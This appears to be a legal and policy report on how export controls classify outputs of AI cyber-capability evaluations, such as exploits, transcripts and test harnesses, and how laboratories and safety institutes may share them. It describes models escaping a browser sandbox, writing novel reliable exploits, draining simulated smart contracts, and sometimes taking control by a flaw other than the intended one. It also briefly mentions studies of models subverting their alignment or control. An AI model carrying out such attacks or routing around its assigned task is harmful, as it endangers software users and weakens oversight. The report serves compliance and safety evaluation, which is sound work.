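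China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities in network products are a bigger obstacle. They bar security researchers from sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The laboratory could report a new browser flaw to the American company that makes the browser, but it would have trouble sending it to a testing institute in London before the flaw was public.

The transcript of a successful run may contain an undisclosed flaw and may reveal the prompts and methods that make the harness work. The laboratory would have to check for both before sending the transcript, and removing the sensitive parts may leave the institutes unable to verify the result.

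## Which evaluation outputs are controlled

The American, British and EU control lists all use the Wassenaar entries on intrusion software, so a classification of an evaluation's outputs under the American wording mostly carries over to Britain and France. China's draft needs separate treatment. Suppose an American laboratory produced the hypothetical package of reports, proofs of concept, exploits, transcripts and a harness by testing models on ordinary commercial software, and has published none of it.

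BIS has answered some of the classification questions, but with human researchers and commercial hacking tools in mind. It does not appear to have said how the entries apply to a model's transcripts or to the harness around the model, so that has to be inferred from the entries' wording.

### What Mythos Preview produced in testing

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show what such files contain. ExploitBench sorts the capabilities it tests into five tiers. Cheng and colleagues report that every model could at least reach or trigger the flaws it was given, which is about what a crash-only proof of concept shows. Mythos Preview went much further and, in more than half of the test environments, escaped the V8 sandbox, which walls off the memory that holds a web page's data.

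The exploits also had to be reliable. The automatic checker replayed the higher-tier tests with the program's memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit couldn't pass by relying on a memorised address. For one flaw from 2023, public exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the benchmark, had once discussed the same approach with someone who wrote an earlier exploit, and they dismissed it as too complex. Lee said no public information described the technique.

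So the flaw was public and patched, but the way of exploiting it was new. Publication removes only the published information from the scope of the regulations, so a laboratory can't assume that a transcript is uncontrolled just because the flaw in it is already public.

An evaluator doesn't always get the exploit it asked for. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview took control of the target in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it didn't use the intended flaw. A transcript filed under one flaw may therefore show how to exploit a different one.

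### Vulnerability reports and crashes

The 12 crash-only proofs of concept are the easiest items to classify. They are unlisted items, or EAR99, because each makes a program stop without running outside instructions and so doesn't meet the definition of intrusion software. Meeting that definition wouldn't change the result, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that even a finished exploit isn't a cybersecurity item.

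Most of the 40 vulnerability reports should be EAR99 too. BIS says the rule doesn't control information about the discovery of a flaw, and that people can freely identify products they believe to be vulnerable. Those statements cover a report that describes where a flaw is, what triggers it and how serious it looks. But a model asked for a report may add a plan for turning a crash into control of the machine, and entry 4E001.c, on technology for developing intrusion software, can cover that plan.

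BIS's *Definitions of Terms* offers a way to separate the two. Controls generally cover only "required" technology, meaning the portion "peculiarly responsible" for giving an item its controlled features. BIS's example is a product that needs a licence only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Techniques A, B and C get it to 399 MHz, and adding D and E takes it past 400, so only D and E are "required".

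In a vulnerability report, the description of the crash corresponds to A, B and C, and the steps that bypass the program's protections and run externally provided instructions correspond to D and E. If the laboratory removes those steps, the rest of the report should be classified as EAR99.

Entry 4E001.a covers technology "according to the General Technology Note", which limits controls to required technology, but 4E001.c omits that phrase. A strict official could therefore read 4E001.c as covering everything necessary for developing an exploit, including the account of the crash. That reading is probably wrong, because the definition of technology itself refers to the General Technology Note, and BIS has said that information about discovering flaws is not controlled.

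### Exploits and the code that delivers them

The five working exploits are EAR99, because BIS has said directly that the cyber entries don't cover exploits, even unpublished ones. This holds whether or not a particular exploit meets the definition of intrusion software, since BIS doesn't control intrusion software itself and an exploit outside the definition isn't in the cyber entries.

An explanation of the same exploit can still be controlled technology. BIS says the rule covers "technical data for developing exploits" but not the exploits themselves. The laboratory could therefore send a French colleague the program without a licence or an exception, but it would need one or the other to send an unpublished memo on how to write the program, unless the memo was part of getting the flaw fixed. BIS draws this line even though a skilled colleague could work out much of the memo from the program.

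This makes comments in the code a problem. Programmers, and AI models even more so, use them to explain what each part of the code does and why. BIS's answer covers the exploit code but doesn't address long comments in the same file, so a cautious laboratory would remove any that amount to instruction.

An exploit chain is a little harder to classify, because one step often delivers the next, and 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified for the "delivery" of intrusion software. But if a program both is intrusion software and delivers it, BIS treats the program as intrusion software, so a chain that runs as one program on the target should be EAR99.

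A separate program that stays on the attacker's side and sends the steps out is different. BIS discussed phone "jailbreaking" tools, which remove the manufacturer's restrictions and often come with working exploits and the code to deliver them. It said that a commercial delivery tool specially designed for such exploits would fall under 4D004. The laboratory should check whether its chain comes with a custom delivery server, because an ordinary web server that hosts the files wasn't designed to deliver exploits.

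Bratus and colleagues predicted this difficulty in 2014. They argued that no clear boundary exists between a program and the tools used to make it, because programmers constantly move useful functions out of individual programs into shared libraries and code generators. If the laboratory's five exploits share a library of reusable parts, the same lines of code might be uncontrolled inside each exploit but look like a 4D004 tool once packaged separately. BIS doesn't say in its answers at what point the code would become controlled.

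### Transcripts that teach exploit development

A transcript can fall under 4E001.c even though nobody wrote it to teach anything. The definition of technology covers information in any form, and it depends on whether the information is necessary for developing an item, not on why somebody recorded it. If a log shows how a model got from a crash to a reliable exploit, with its reasoning and its corrected mistakes, a reader can learn from it much as from a manual. (This assumes that a model's output can be technology at all, which seems right but which BIS hadn't confirmed when the question arose in June 2026.)

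Possibly only a few of the 900 transcripts are like this. On ExploitBench, at least 21 of Mythos Preview's 246 transcripts record a complete exploit, and none of the other models Anthropic ran produced one. The share will be larger for newer models, but someone has to find the relevant transcripts however few there are.

A transcript is a strong candidate for control under 4E001.c if its exploit defeats a protection and runs externally supplied instructions, and the method isn't already public. Small changes can be enough to make the method new. Under the regulations, modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item, and know-how for the modified design counts as technology for the new item. A model that substantially improves a public exploit may therefore produce controlled know-how about the improved version.

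Transcripts of failed runs are mostly safer to share. If the model only read code and caused crashes, the transcript contains little more than a vulnerability report does. But a failed run's transcript can still fall under the entry, because "development" includes design research and the testing of prototypes. If the model defeated the sandbox and then ran out of time, the transcript could still contain the most valuable part of an exploit.

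Exploits that a model wrote with the target's defences switched off may not count as intrusion software. The main ExploitGym results come from such runs. Intrusion software must either evade monitoring tools or defeat protective countermeasures, and an exploit can't defeat a countermeasure that isn't running. If an exploit isn't intrusion software, the know-how for developing it isn't 4E001.c technology.

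Bratus and colleagues would regard this distinction as arbitrary. They argued that a security analyst treats every obstacle to an attack alike, whether it was designed as a protection or arose by accident. That is persuasive as engineering, but the legal definition singles out protective countermeasures. The laboratory's real difficulty is factual, because switching off the benchmark's optional defences may leave others running, such as the processor's block on executing data. Know-how can also be "required" for a controlled item even if uncontrolled items share it, so a method developed with the defences off may still be "required" for an exploit that works with them on.

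SCONE-bench, another test that Cheng and colleagues describe, provides a clearer example of a serious attack outside the definition. Models had to steal money from smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. In simulation, Mythos Preview took the equivalent of $35 million. Such an attack typically exploits a mistake in the contract's rules. Unless it also hides from monitoring tools or gets past a protection such as a sandbox, it isn't intrusion software, and 4E001.c doesn't cover an explanation of how it works.

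The laboratory could avoid most of this work by sending less. A table showing which model reached which tier for which flaw isn't information necessary for developing an exploit, and neither is the number of turns a model took or the cost of each run. Only a recipient who wants to check the scores or study how the model reasons needs the full transcripts.

### Applying the "specially designed" test to the harness

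The harness is the hardest item in the package to classify. Entry 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified for the "generation" of intrusion software, and writing exploits, as an AI agent does, is certainly a form of generation. BIS's examples of 4D004 tools mostly concern delivery and control, so they offer little guidance on generation.

The US definition of "specially designed" has two stages, which BIS tells exporters to apply in order. An item meets the first stage if, as a result of its development, it has properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the functions that the control list entry describes. Parts, accessories and software can also meet it if they are made for use in or with a listed commodity. The second stage removes items that fit one of six exclusions, several of which apply to software.

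BIS explains the first stage with a garage door opener. One control entry covers devices specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener could conceivably trigger a charge, since it sends a coded signal that makes another device act. But it isn't specially designed for that purpose, because it has a short range and simple coding, and nothing about it is specific to explosives. A transmitter with a long range, interference-resistant coding and signals meant for blasting caps would be. An item's properties must have a "direct and proximate causal relationship" with the controlled function, one that is "central or special" to it.

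By this standard, a general-purpose coding harness is not specially designed for writing exploits. In ExploitGym, for example, the Claude models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary harness for programming work. It lets a model read files, run commands and keep track of a long task, all of which help with fixing a payroll system as well as with writing exploits.

A harness built to make exploits succeed might supply a library of exploit components, tools for adapting them to a target, and a procedure that combines the best parts of several failed attempts. These properties are peculiar to exploit generation, so the harness probably falls under 4D004. Bratus and colleagues argued that generating an exploit is the surest way to prove that a flaw is dangerous and to decide which flaws to fix first, but the entry makes no allowance for this defensive value.

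To help determine whether its harness is controlled, a laboratory could run the same model in that harness and in a plain one. If the model writes working exploits only in the laboratory's harness, that is evidence that the harness is responsible for them. It wouldn't be conclusive, since better memory might improve every kind of long task, so the laboratory should also compare the two harnesses on ordinary programming. An advantage only on exploits would strongly suggest that the harness falls under 4D004.

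Many evaluation harnesses fall somewhere in between. ExploitBench's harness supplies the flawed program, limits the model to 300 turns and scores the result. One version also prompts the model to continue if it stops early. These distinctive features mostly measure exploits rather than generate them. An official could reply that the whole harness exists to make a model generate exploits to measure. The first view seems better, because the legal test depends on what the software's properties do and not only on why somebody assembled it, but careful lawyers could disagree.

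### The exclusions and the word "modified"

If a harness passes the first stage, the laboratory can check whether an exclusion releases it. One exclusion covers software with the same function and performance as an unlisted item already in production. A second covers software developed for general purposes, and a third covers software that its developers knew would be used with both listed and unlisted items. To rely on either of the last two, the laboratory needs documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts. A planning document from that time describing "a general agent for long software tasks" would help a great deal, but one describing "a system to maximise exploit success" would hurt the laboratory's case, and documents written later could not fix that.

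The exclusion for software developed exclusively for use in or with EAR99 items probably doesn't release exploit generators. Since BIS classifies exploits as EAR99, a laboratory could argue that its generator is made only for use with EAR99 software and so can't be specially designed. But the same argument would release every tool for delivering or controlling intrusion software and leave 4D004 with almost nothing to cover. BIS says that the entry does cover tools specially designed to launch exploits, so it evidently doesn't read the exclusion this way.

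Entry 4D004 covers software "specially designed" or modified for the listed purposes, but the six exclusions are part of the definition of "specially designed" and don't cover modified software. If the laboratory adds exploit-writing tools to a general coding harness, the original harness might not be controlled because it is general-purpose software. The laboratory's copy, however, has been modified to generate exploits, and on a literal reading no exclusion applies to it. BIS hasn't addressed this point in its published answers. It would be safer to keep the added tools in a separate module and classify that module on its own.

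If the harness does fall under 4D004, then 4E001.a can cover unpublished information necessary to build or use it, and 4D001.a can cover software specially designed to develop it. A developer can avoid these controls by publishing the harness, as Anthropic did with the SCONE-bench harness and dataset.

### Models and penetration-testing products

A general-purpose model that can write exploits isn't specially designed to do so, for the same reason the coding harness isn't. Its developers trained it for many kinds of work, and the properties that make it good at writing exploits also make it good at finding ordinary bugs. The Commerce Department didn't cite the cyber entries in its June order against Anthropic's models, which is consistent with this reading.

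The case for applying 4D004 is strong when a developer takes a general model and trains it further by rewarding working exploits, provided that model weights are software. The new model has properties that result from its development and bear directly on generating intrusion software, and the developer has also modified it for that purpose. However, BIS classified weights as technology, not software, in entry 4E091, which stayed in the regulations until November 2026. If weights are technology, 4D004 can't apply to them, and it is unclear whether 4E001 would, because no one can read the know-how in a model's weights.

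A model with its safeguards removed for testing is a weaker candidate for control, because removing them reduces refusals without adding capabilities. An official might still treat the removal as a modification for generating exploits if the laboratory removed only the cyber safeguards and had no other reason to do so.

BIS distinguishes between penetration-testing products that launch exploits and those that scan for flaws, and adding an AI model shouldn't change that. A scanner that uses a model to find flaws is still a scanner. A product that also writes an exploit for each flaw and launches it against the client's network falls under 4D004, unless its encryption places it under another entry.

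### Whether measuring a model is vulnerability disclosure

The 4E001 entries don't apply to vulnerability disclosure, so a laboratory that could describe its evaluation as vulnerability disclosure could send every transcript without a licence or an exception. Under the definition, the recipient must be responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the fix, and the purpose must be to resolve the flaw.

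The law firm Akin Gump gives the best support for a generous reading. In *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, the firm points out that the definition covers a "process", and compares it with the international standard ISO/IEC 29147, under which disclosure runs from receiving a report to publishing a fix. The firm understands the process to include searching for, testing and analysing vulnerabilities as well as reporting them. An AI cyber evaluation involves much of this work. BIS also takes a fairly broad view of who counts as responsible for a fix, giving as examples software developers, bug bounty organisers, companies' internal security teams and standards organisations. It accepts that some training exercises qualify.

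Testing and disclosure overlap in practice. The search that demonstrated Mythos Preview's ability also produced the reports that software makers needed. When Anthropic described the findings, over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched.

An evaluator could also argue that sending a model's developer a transcript of a failed safeguard, so that the developer can repair it, closely resembles vulnerability disclosure. BIS describes a vulnerability as "a weakness in a vendor's software or hardware". A jailbreak is arguably a weakness in the developer's software, and the developer is responsible for fixing it. No authority seems to have endorsed this argument, but it doesn't require stretching the definition.

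The exemption doesn't cover the ordinary exchange, in which two institutes compare how well several models attack a browser. BIS has said that it doesn't cover sharing for general research if the recipient isn't responsible for remediation. BIS gave a similar answer about 4D004 tools for private customers in countries such as China, saying that helping a customer increase its security expertise isn't enough. Even Akin Gump, which reads the word "process" broadly, accepts that the disclosure must go to someone responsible for the fix.

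The evaluators' own descriptions support the same conclusion. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* states that the purpose of its tests was to assess the model's abilities. AISI used simulated attacks on networks and capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model attacks a practice target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Practice targets have no outside users who need a fix. ExploitBench and ExploitGym use real flaws, but the software's makers had already patched them.

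Measuring a model's capability isn't, in itself, vulnerability disclosure. This is a fairly safe inference from BIS's answer on general research, which closely fits the situation. If a test turns up a new flaw, the laboratory can send the software's maker a full explanation under the vulnerability disclosure exemption. Sending the same explanation to another evaluator for comparison is a separate export for a different purpose, and the laboratory has to classify it again.

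### Code-breaking results

Some evaluations ask models to attack encryption instead of software flaws, and their results come under other entries. BIS defines cryptanalysis as studying an encryption system, or its inputs and outputs, to work out "confidential variables" (such as secret keys) or other sensitive data. GW Thompson Law explains that equipment designed to defeat cryptography in this way moved from the general encryption entry to its own entry, 5A004. BIS puts testing software that cracks passwords or spoofs security protocols under 5D002, and the related know-how under 5E002.

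Because these entries take priority over 4D004, the laboratory should check whether its harness gives the model a password cracker.

The exemption for vulnerability disclosure is in a note to 4E001 and covers only 4E001.a and 4E001.c. If a model finds a way to recover secret keys from a foreign company's product, an unpublished explanation of the method could be 5E002 technology. The note wouldn't exempt that explanation, even if the laboratory sent it to the company so the company could fix the flaw. The laboratory would have to rely on the encryption exception or on publication. The drafters may not have noticed this gap.

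Whether the controls cover attacks on digital signatures, which prove who wrote a file and that nobody has altered it, is less certain. BIS says that the encryption category doesn't cover signature functions, but that answer is about products that use signatures. A program that recovers someone's secret signing key derives a confidential variable, so it seems to fit the definition of cryptanalysis even though the encryption controls don't cover the product it attacks. A purely mathematical result about a signature scheme is less likely to be covered, and a team that intends to publish it can probably rely on the exclusion for fundamental research.

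### Tools for military or intelligence use

BIS states that exploits are uncontrolled, but warns that "military offensive cyberspace exploits" may be defence articles under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In that case, neither the EAR99 classification nor License Exception ACE would help.

The relevant entry, Category XI(b) of the US Munitions List, covers electronic systems, equipment or software "specially designed for intelligence purposes" that collect, monitor, exploit or analyse information from the electromagnetic spectrum, "regardless of transmission medium". "Exploit" here means gathering intelligence from signals, not attacking a software flaw. It is debatable whether a program that takes over a browser does this, but one a contractor built to intercept a target's communications comes much closer to fitting the entry.

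The words "or software" are in the entry only temporarily. *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) explains that the State Department revised the paragraph in 2014 and then realised that exporters might think it no longer covered some intelligence-analysis software. The department temporarily restored the wider wording in 2015 and has kept extending it, most recently in August 2026 for another two years. Unless the department acts again, the shorter text returns on 30 August 2028. Such software might still be controlled after that, because a separate paragraph covers software directly related to the listed systems.

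The laboratory's exploits should be outside Category XI(b), because it wrote them to measure models, not for intelligence work. That could change if an intelligence agency commissioned the harness or specified what the exploits should collect. The way an evaluator uses the transcripts can also trigger controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes beside the 4E001 entries that ITAR covers military training of foreign units, so an evaluator who used the transcripts to instruct a foreign cyber command could face arms controls on the training even if the files themselves were EAR99.

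### The package item by item

In the table, "stated" means BIS has given the answer for that kind of item, and "inferred" means the answer follows only from the wording of the controls or from a BIS answer about something similar. The last two rows cover items that aren't in the package but could easily be in a similar one.

| Item | Likely entry | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability reports on the flaw alone | EAR99 | High | Stated |
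| Vulnerability reports that explain how to build an exploit | 4E001.c for that part | Medium | Inferred |
| Crash-only proofs of concept | EAR99 | High | Inferred |
| Working exploits | EAR99 | High | Stated |
| Exploit chain that runs as one program | EAR99 | Fairly high | Inferred |
| Separate custom program that delivers the chain | 4D004 | Medium | Inferred |
| Transcripts of complete exploits that defeat protections by unpublished methods | 4E001.c | Fairly high | Inferred |
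| Transcripts of exploits written with defences off | Possibly 4E001.c | Low | Inferred |
| Transcripts that get no further than a crash | EAR99 | Fairly high | Inferred |
| Harness for general coding | Not 4D004 | High | Inferred |
| Harness that mainly runs and scores tests | Probably not 4D004 | Low | Inferred |
| Harness built or modified to make exploits succeed | 4D004 | Medium | Inferred |
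| Password-cracking or similar code-breaking software | 5D002 | High | Stated |
| Tool built to intercept communications for an intelligence agency | Munitions List XI(b) | Medium | Inferred |

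## Who may send the package to whom

Institutes, laboratories and contractors already give each other access to models, transcripts and offices. In what they have published about these arrangements, they often discuss confidentiality but rarely export law. Whether a controlled file needs a licence depends heavily on who receives it, so a transcript that can be sent from California to London without a licence may need one to be sent on to Singapore.

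### What is known about current sharing

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to share information and test models together, and in 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3. The wider international network of institutes, which includes Japan, Singapore and Kenya, ran a joint exercise in 2025 that included cybersecurity tasks for AI agents. Outsiders can't tell from the published scores which files crossed a border or whether anyone asked for permission to send them.

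Laboratories have shared early models with outside testers for several years. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reports working with the American and British institutes and with the private evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now called Irregular). It gave outside assessors both early versions and final candidates of its o3 model. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* adds that outside assessments of GPT-5 included offensive cybersecurity. In tests like these, the evaluator may end up with exploits to send back to the laboratory that supplied the model.

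In autumn 2026 the laboratories began bringing evaluators inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices, using the company's equipment. Anthropic also hired Accenture, whose work includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's London-founded AI business, leads that work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

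OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in November. The assessment protocols include a secure on-site environment and periods for responsible disclosure. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control.

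The nonprofit Transluce has published its terms in more detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work at OpenAI, on OpenAI's devices, with access to "a large number of transcripts" from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It can also ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

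Transluce doesn't mention exploits, export control or the nationality of its staff, which is understandable because the pilot is about behaviour such as deception, not hacking. But a transcript from a training run could contain a working attack, and if someone read it in San Francisco, their nationality would matter for export control.

Companies give mostly commercial reasons for withholding information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's October announcement gives a second reason, that some safety information could help malicious actors. This doesn't prove that the companies ignore export law, because they may have unpublished contract clauses on it.

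### The six routes

Most of the hypothetical package is EAR99, including the crash-only proofs of concept, the working exploits and reports that only describe a flaw. An American laboratory can normally send these files along any of its routes without a licence. The difficult parts are:

- transcripts and report passages that explain how to build an exploit by an unpublished method (4E001.c)
- the harness, if the laboratory built or modified it to make exploits succeed
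- any separate program that delivers the exploit chain.

Assume that the harness does fall under 4D004, so that the table shows the stricter result. "Know-how" means the 4E001.c material.

| Route | Know-how | Harness or delivery program |
|---|---|---|
| US laboratory to the British institute | No licence | No licence |
| British institute to the American institute | A general licence probably covers it | A general licence probably covers it |
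| US laboratory to a US contractor with foreign staff | ACE covers most nationalities | Source code as for know-how; compiled program not restricted |
| US laboratory to a private contractor in Israel | ACE | ACE |
| British institute to Singapore or Kenya | Individual or open licence, unless the Crown is exempt | Individual or open licence, unless the Crown is exempt |
| US laboratory to a private vendor in China, to fix a flaw | Not controlled | ACE, if the vendor needs it for the repair |

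These answers cover ordinary cases, but the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that other rules, such as sanctions or the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that face special restrictions, can still require a licence. An is-informed letter from the bureau can also impose that requirement immediately.

### A US laboratory to the British institute

Sending the package to AISI is the easiest route. The United States dropped the relevant licence requirement for Britain in 2024, so the laboratory can email the package without using ACE, even though AISI is a government body. The laboratory should first remove any password cracker, because the encryption rules still cover code-breaking software.

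The files remain subject to US law after they arrive. If a French member of AISI's staff reads a controlled transcript in London, the US treats this as a reexport to France, although Britain doesn't regard it as a transfer. Licence Exception ACE normally permits this without a licence. The version reproduced from eCFR covers such "deemed reexports" as well as deemed exports, except to nationals of the embargoed countries. An Iranian colleague would therefore need a US licence to read the same transcript.

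AISI must also check US and British law before forwarding the files. Under US law, ACE would let AISI send the harness to a French ministry but not to a Chinese one. If the laboratory knows that AISI plans to pass the harness to someone else, it should first check the rules for that recipient too.

A short covering note would prevent many mistakes. In it, the sender could give each file's classification, identify the files that contain American material and ask AISI to get the laboratory's agreement before forwarding them. Without such a note, an evaluator in London might reasonably assume that they need no licence to forward a file that arrived without one.

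### The British institute to the American one

If AISI has run its own tests and wants to send the results to CAISI, British law is the main concern. The retained British version of general authorisation EU001 includes the United States as a destination and probably covers both the know-how and the harness. AISI may not need the authorisation if the Crown is exempt from the licensing rules.

Some European officials think export controls can apply to exploits themselves. The disagreement has little practical effect here, because a general licence for the harness would probably cover the exploits too.

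Once the files reach the United States, they become subject to the EAR, even if British staff wrote every line. CAISI can then give them to an American laboratory as a domestic transfer, but showing a controlled transcript to a foreign engineer there is a deemed export. Sending the files abroad again is also an export.

License Exception GOV can help with that last step. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it covers exports made by, consigned to, or made for or on behalf of a US government department or agency. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it could use GOV to send a harness to a foreign institute as part of its official work. An American contractor sending the harness on CAISI's behalf might also be able to use it.

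This part of GOV depends on the US government's involvement, so a laboratory can't rely on it just because the recipient is a foreign government body. If CAISI has asked the laboratory to take part in a joint test, the laboratory should get the request and the authorisation in writing, because the exception places conditions on contractors' work for agencies.

GOV also has provisions for cooperating foreign governments, with their own lists of countries and excluded items. BIS's answers on the cyber rule refer only to the part of GOV about the US government. A laboratory would have to check the current exclusions before using the foreign-government provisions. It would seldom have a reason to use them, because exports of these items to Britain don't need an exception and ACE already covers government bodies in countries outside Group D.

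### A US contractor with foreign staff

A laboratory that sends the package from San Francisco to a contractor in Boston isn't exporting it to the contractor. But the contractor makes a deemed export when a foreign employee reads the controlled transcripts or the harness's source code. Suppose the contractor's team includes a Briton, a French citizen, a Chinese citizen and an Iranian citizen, all on work visas.

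The Briton needs no licence. ACE covers the French engineer, and it covers the Chinese one unless he is acting for the Chinese government. The Iranian engineer needs a licence unless she has a US green card, in which case she isn't a foreign person under the regulations and can read everything.

The contractor doesn't need to keep any of them away from the finished exploits or a compiled copy of the harness, because the deemed export rule doesn't cover compiled programs. The Iranian engineer can therefore lawfully run the harness in Boston, but she can't read its source code and shouldn't read the controlled transcripts it produces.

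If the Chinese engineer opens a controlled transcript while visiting his parents in Shanghai, he has taken it to a D:1 country instead of receiving it in the United States. ACE is much narrower there for private recipients. A separate exception for tools of the trade might apply to his work laptop, but the contractor should check its conditions before he leaves. Blocking access to the files from abroad would be simpler.

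The laboratory can't leave these problems to the contractor. If it sends the package knowing that the contractor is about to let an Iranian engineer read controlled source code without a licence, it could break the rule against proceeding with a transaction while knowing that a violation will follow. It should at least ask whether the contractor has foreign staff on the project and how it controls their access.

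### A contractor in Israel

Although Israel is in Group D, it isn't in D:1 or D:5, so ACE lets the laboratory send both the harness and the know-how to a private Israeli contractor for ordinary research. The laboratory doesn't have to show that anyone is fixing a flaw.

The result changes if the contractor is acting for the Israeli government. Suppose the laboratory hires a firm in Tel Aviv to repeat its tests, and the firm also has a contract with the defence ministry. The firm can receive the harness for the laboratory's project, but the same permission doesn't let it receive or use the harness for the ministry's project. Israel's national incident response team has a limited exception, but that exception doesn't cover a general comparison of AI models.

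Past military service doesn't make an engineer a government end user. A reservist is a harder case, because the laboratory needs to be confident that she won't take the harness back to her unit. A written promise to use the files only for the laboratory's project would help, though it wouldn't protect a laboratory that had good reason to think the promise was false.

The laboratory also could not use ACE if it had reason to expect the firm to use the harness to break into, for example, a journalist's phone. Israel has its own export controls, which the contractor has to check before sending any findings back to California.

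### A network member outside the favoured groups

If AISI wanted to share the package with institutes in Singapore and Kenya, it would need an individual or open licence for the controlled files unless the Crown is exempt. Neither country is a destination under the retained EU001, and membership of the international network doesn't authorise exports.

Sending the same files from the United States is easier because neither country is in Group D. An American laboratory can use ACE to send them to both, even though their institutes are government bodies. CAISI could use ACE or possibly GOV. A joint exercise might therefore need fewer licences if the American participant distributed the harness to everyone.

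But AISI can't avoid British law by sending its own controlled files through the United States when it knows they are going to Kenya. This route works only for files already in the United States. If AISI adds its own code to an American harness, it may need to comply with both countries' rules before sending the new version to Kenya.

The American laboratory would need a US licence to send the controlled transcripts for comparison to an institute whose government is in Group D, because ACE treats such an institute as a government end user even if it only does research.

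### A flaw reported to a vendor in China

Suppose one of the 40 vulnerability reports concerns an office program from a private Chinese company. The laboratory doesn't need a licence to send the company the report, the exploit and an explanation of how to build the exploit, because the explanation falls under the exemption for vulnerability disclosure.

The laboratory may want to send the harness too, so that the company can test its fix. ACE permits this unless the company is a government end user. A good bug report rarely needs the whole harness, so the laboratory can usually avoid the question by leaving it out.

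The Entity List is a more serious obstacle. Know-how that qualifies as vulnerability disclosure is generally EAR99, but it is still subject to the regulations. If a vendor's entry on the list requires a licence for all items subject to the regulations, emailing the vendor an exploit requires one, even if doing so would help protect its customers. The laboratory should look up the vendor before sending it anything unpublished, and check whether the entry makes an exception for security reports.

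The transcripts may also describe flaws in other companies' products, such as a browser flaw that the model found while trying to exploit the office program. The office company isn't responsible for fixing the browser, so the exemption doesn't cover sending it an explanation of how to exploit that flaw. The laboratory should send the company only the extract about its own flaw and report the browser flaw to the browser's maker.

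A lawful report can still be risky, because China's 2021 rules require the vendor to tell the industry ministry about a flaw within two days of learning of it, which may be long before customers have a patch. This duty doesn't remove the US exemption, but it is a good reason to send no more detail than the repair requires. If the laboratory knows that the exploit is going to a military intelligence unit, separate restrictions on such users apply, even to EAR99 items.

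### Publication before and after a fix

Publishing the files would remove almost all of these differences, because the US, British and EU controls all exempt public material. Even the Iranian engineer could then read the know-how and the harness's source code.

A closed website for approved evaluators doesn't count as publication, even if it has hundreds of users in many countries, because those users can't pass the files on without restriction. A laboratory that shares files this way therefore can't claim the legal benefits of publication.

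Publication is often the most dangerous way to comply. A vendor may need weeks to fix a flaw and its customers months to install the fix, but a capable model can turn a published description into an exploit within hours. The laboratory also can't take back a published exploit if it later learns that the flaw affects more products than it thought.

Publishing a transcript may still be unsafe after the flaw is fixed. Some hospitals and factories run old software that is hard to update, and readers may learn a technique from the transcript that works on other flaws. The laboratory could publish a short description and its scores when the patch comes out, and withhold the full transcript until most users have installed the patch. Export law still applies to the transcript while it is withheld.

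Publishing the harness is a separate decision. If the harness contains no undisclosed flaws, publishing it may help other institutes repeat the test and would settle the 4D004 problem. Avoiding some paperwork is a poor reason to publish it, though, because publication would also help attackers, and could help them substantially if models write working exploits only with that harness.

### Sending less and testing on site

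The scores and test settings aren't controlled, and they are often enough for a foreign institute to repeat the experiment. If the experiment uses a public benchmark, the laboratory might not have to send the institute any new code.

The laboratory can also send a cryptographic hash of each exploit, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the file. Once the flaw has a fix, the laboratory can release the exploit, and the institute can check that it matches the hash. A match proves that the laboratory had the file when it sent the hash, but the institute can't check that the exploit works until the laboratory releases it.

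If the institute does need transcripts, the laboratory can use the benchmark's automatic scores to help sort all 900, which is much more practical than asking a lawyer to read every one. It could put runs that reached only a crash in one group and send the rest to an expert. It should also check a sample from the first group, because failed runs can contain controlled know-how too.

Another option is to bring the evaluator to the files, as Anthropic and OpenAI are doing. An on-site system makes copying harder and lets the owner record who opened what. It doesn't prevent a deemed export, because a foreign visitor who reads controlled know-how in San Francisco has received it. British visitors need no licence for this, and most other visitors can use ACE, though a visitor from a Group D government's institute generally can't.

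Keeping the tools on the laboratory's server can help evaluators who remain in their own country. Running a testing tool from an American server isn't an export, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says that the EAR don't control services as such. An American contractor could therefore run the tests for a foreign institute and send back only the scores.

If the foreign evaluator controls the server herself, the laboratory should be more careful about what appears on her screen. BIS's older advice on cloud software supports the view that she hasn't received the harness, but she may receive controlled know-how if she can read its source code or a detailed transcript. The laboratory could show her whether each attack succeeded and keep the explanation on the server.

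Teams of mixed nationality can work more easily in London, because British law generally lets foreign staff read controlled files there. AISI could therefore bring evaluators from several countries together to study its own transcripts, though the visitors would need to leave their copies in the UK. American transcripts would be harder to share this way, because US rules on deemed reexports would still apply to them.

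### Control plans, licences and rulings

A technology control plan turns these rules into instructions that staff can follow. For this package, it could require the laboratory to:

- label each file with its classification and the reason for it
- keep controlled source code and transcripts in a separate folder
- record the citizenship and any relevant government work of the foreign staff who need access
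- block downloads from abroad
- name the person who must approve each new recipient.

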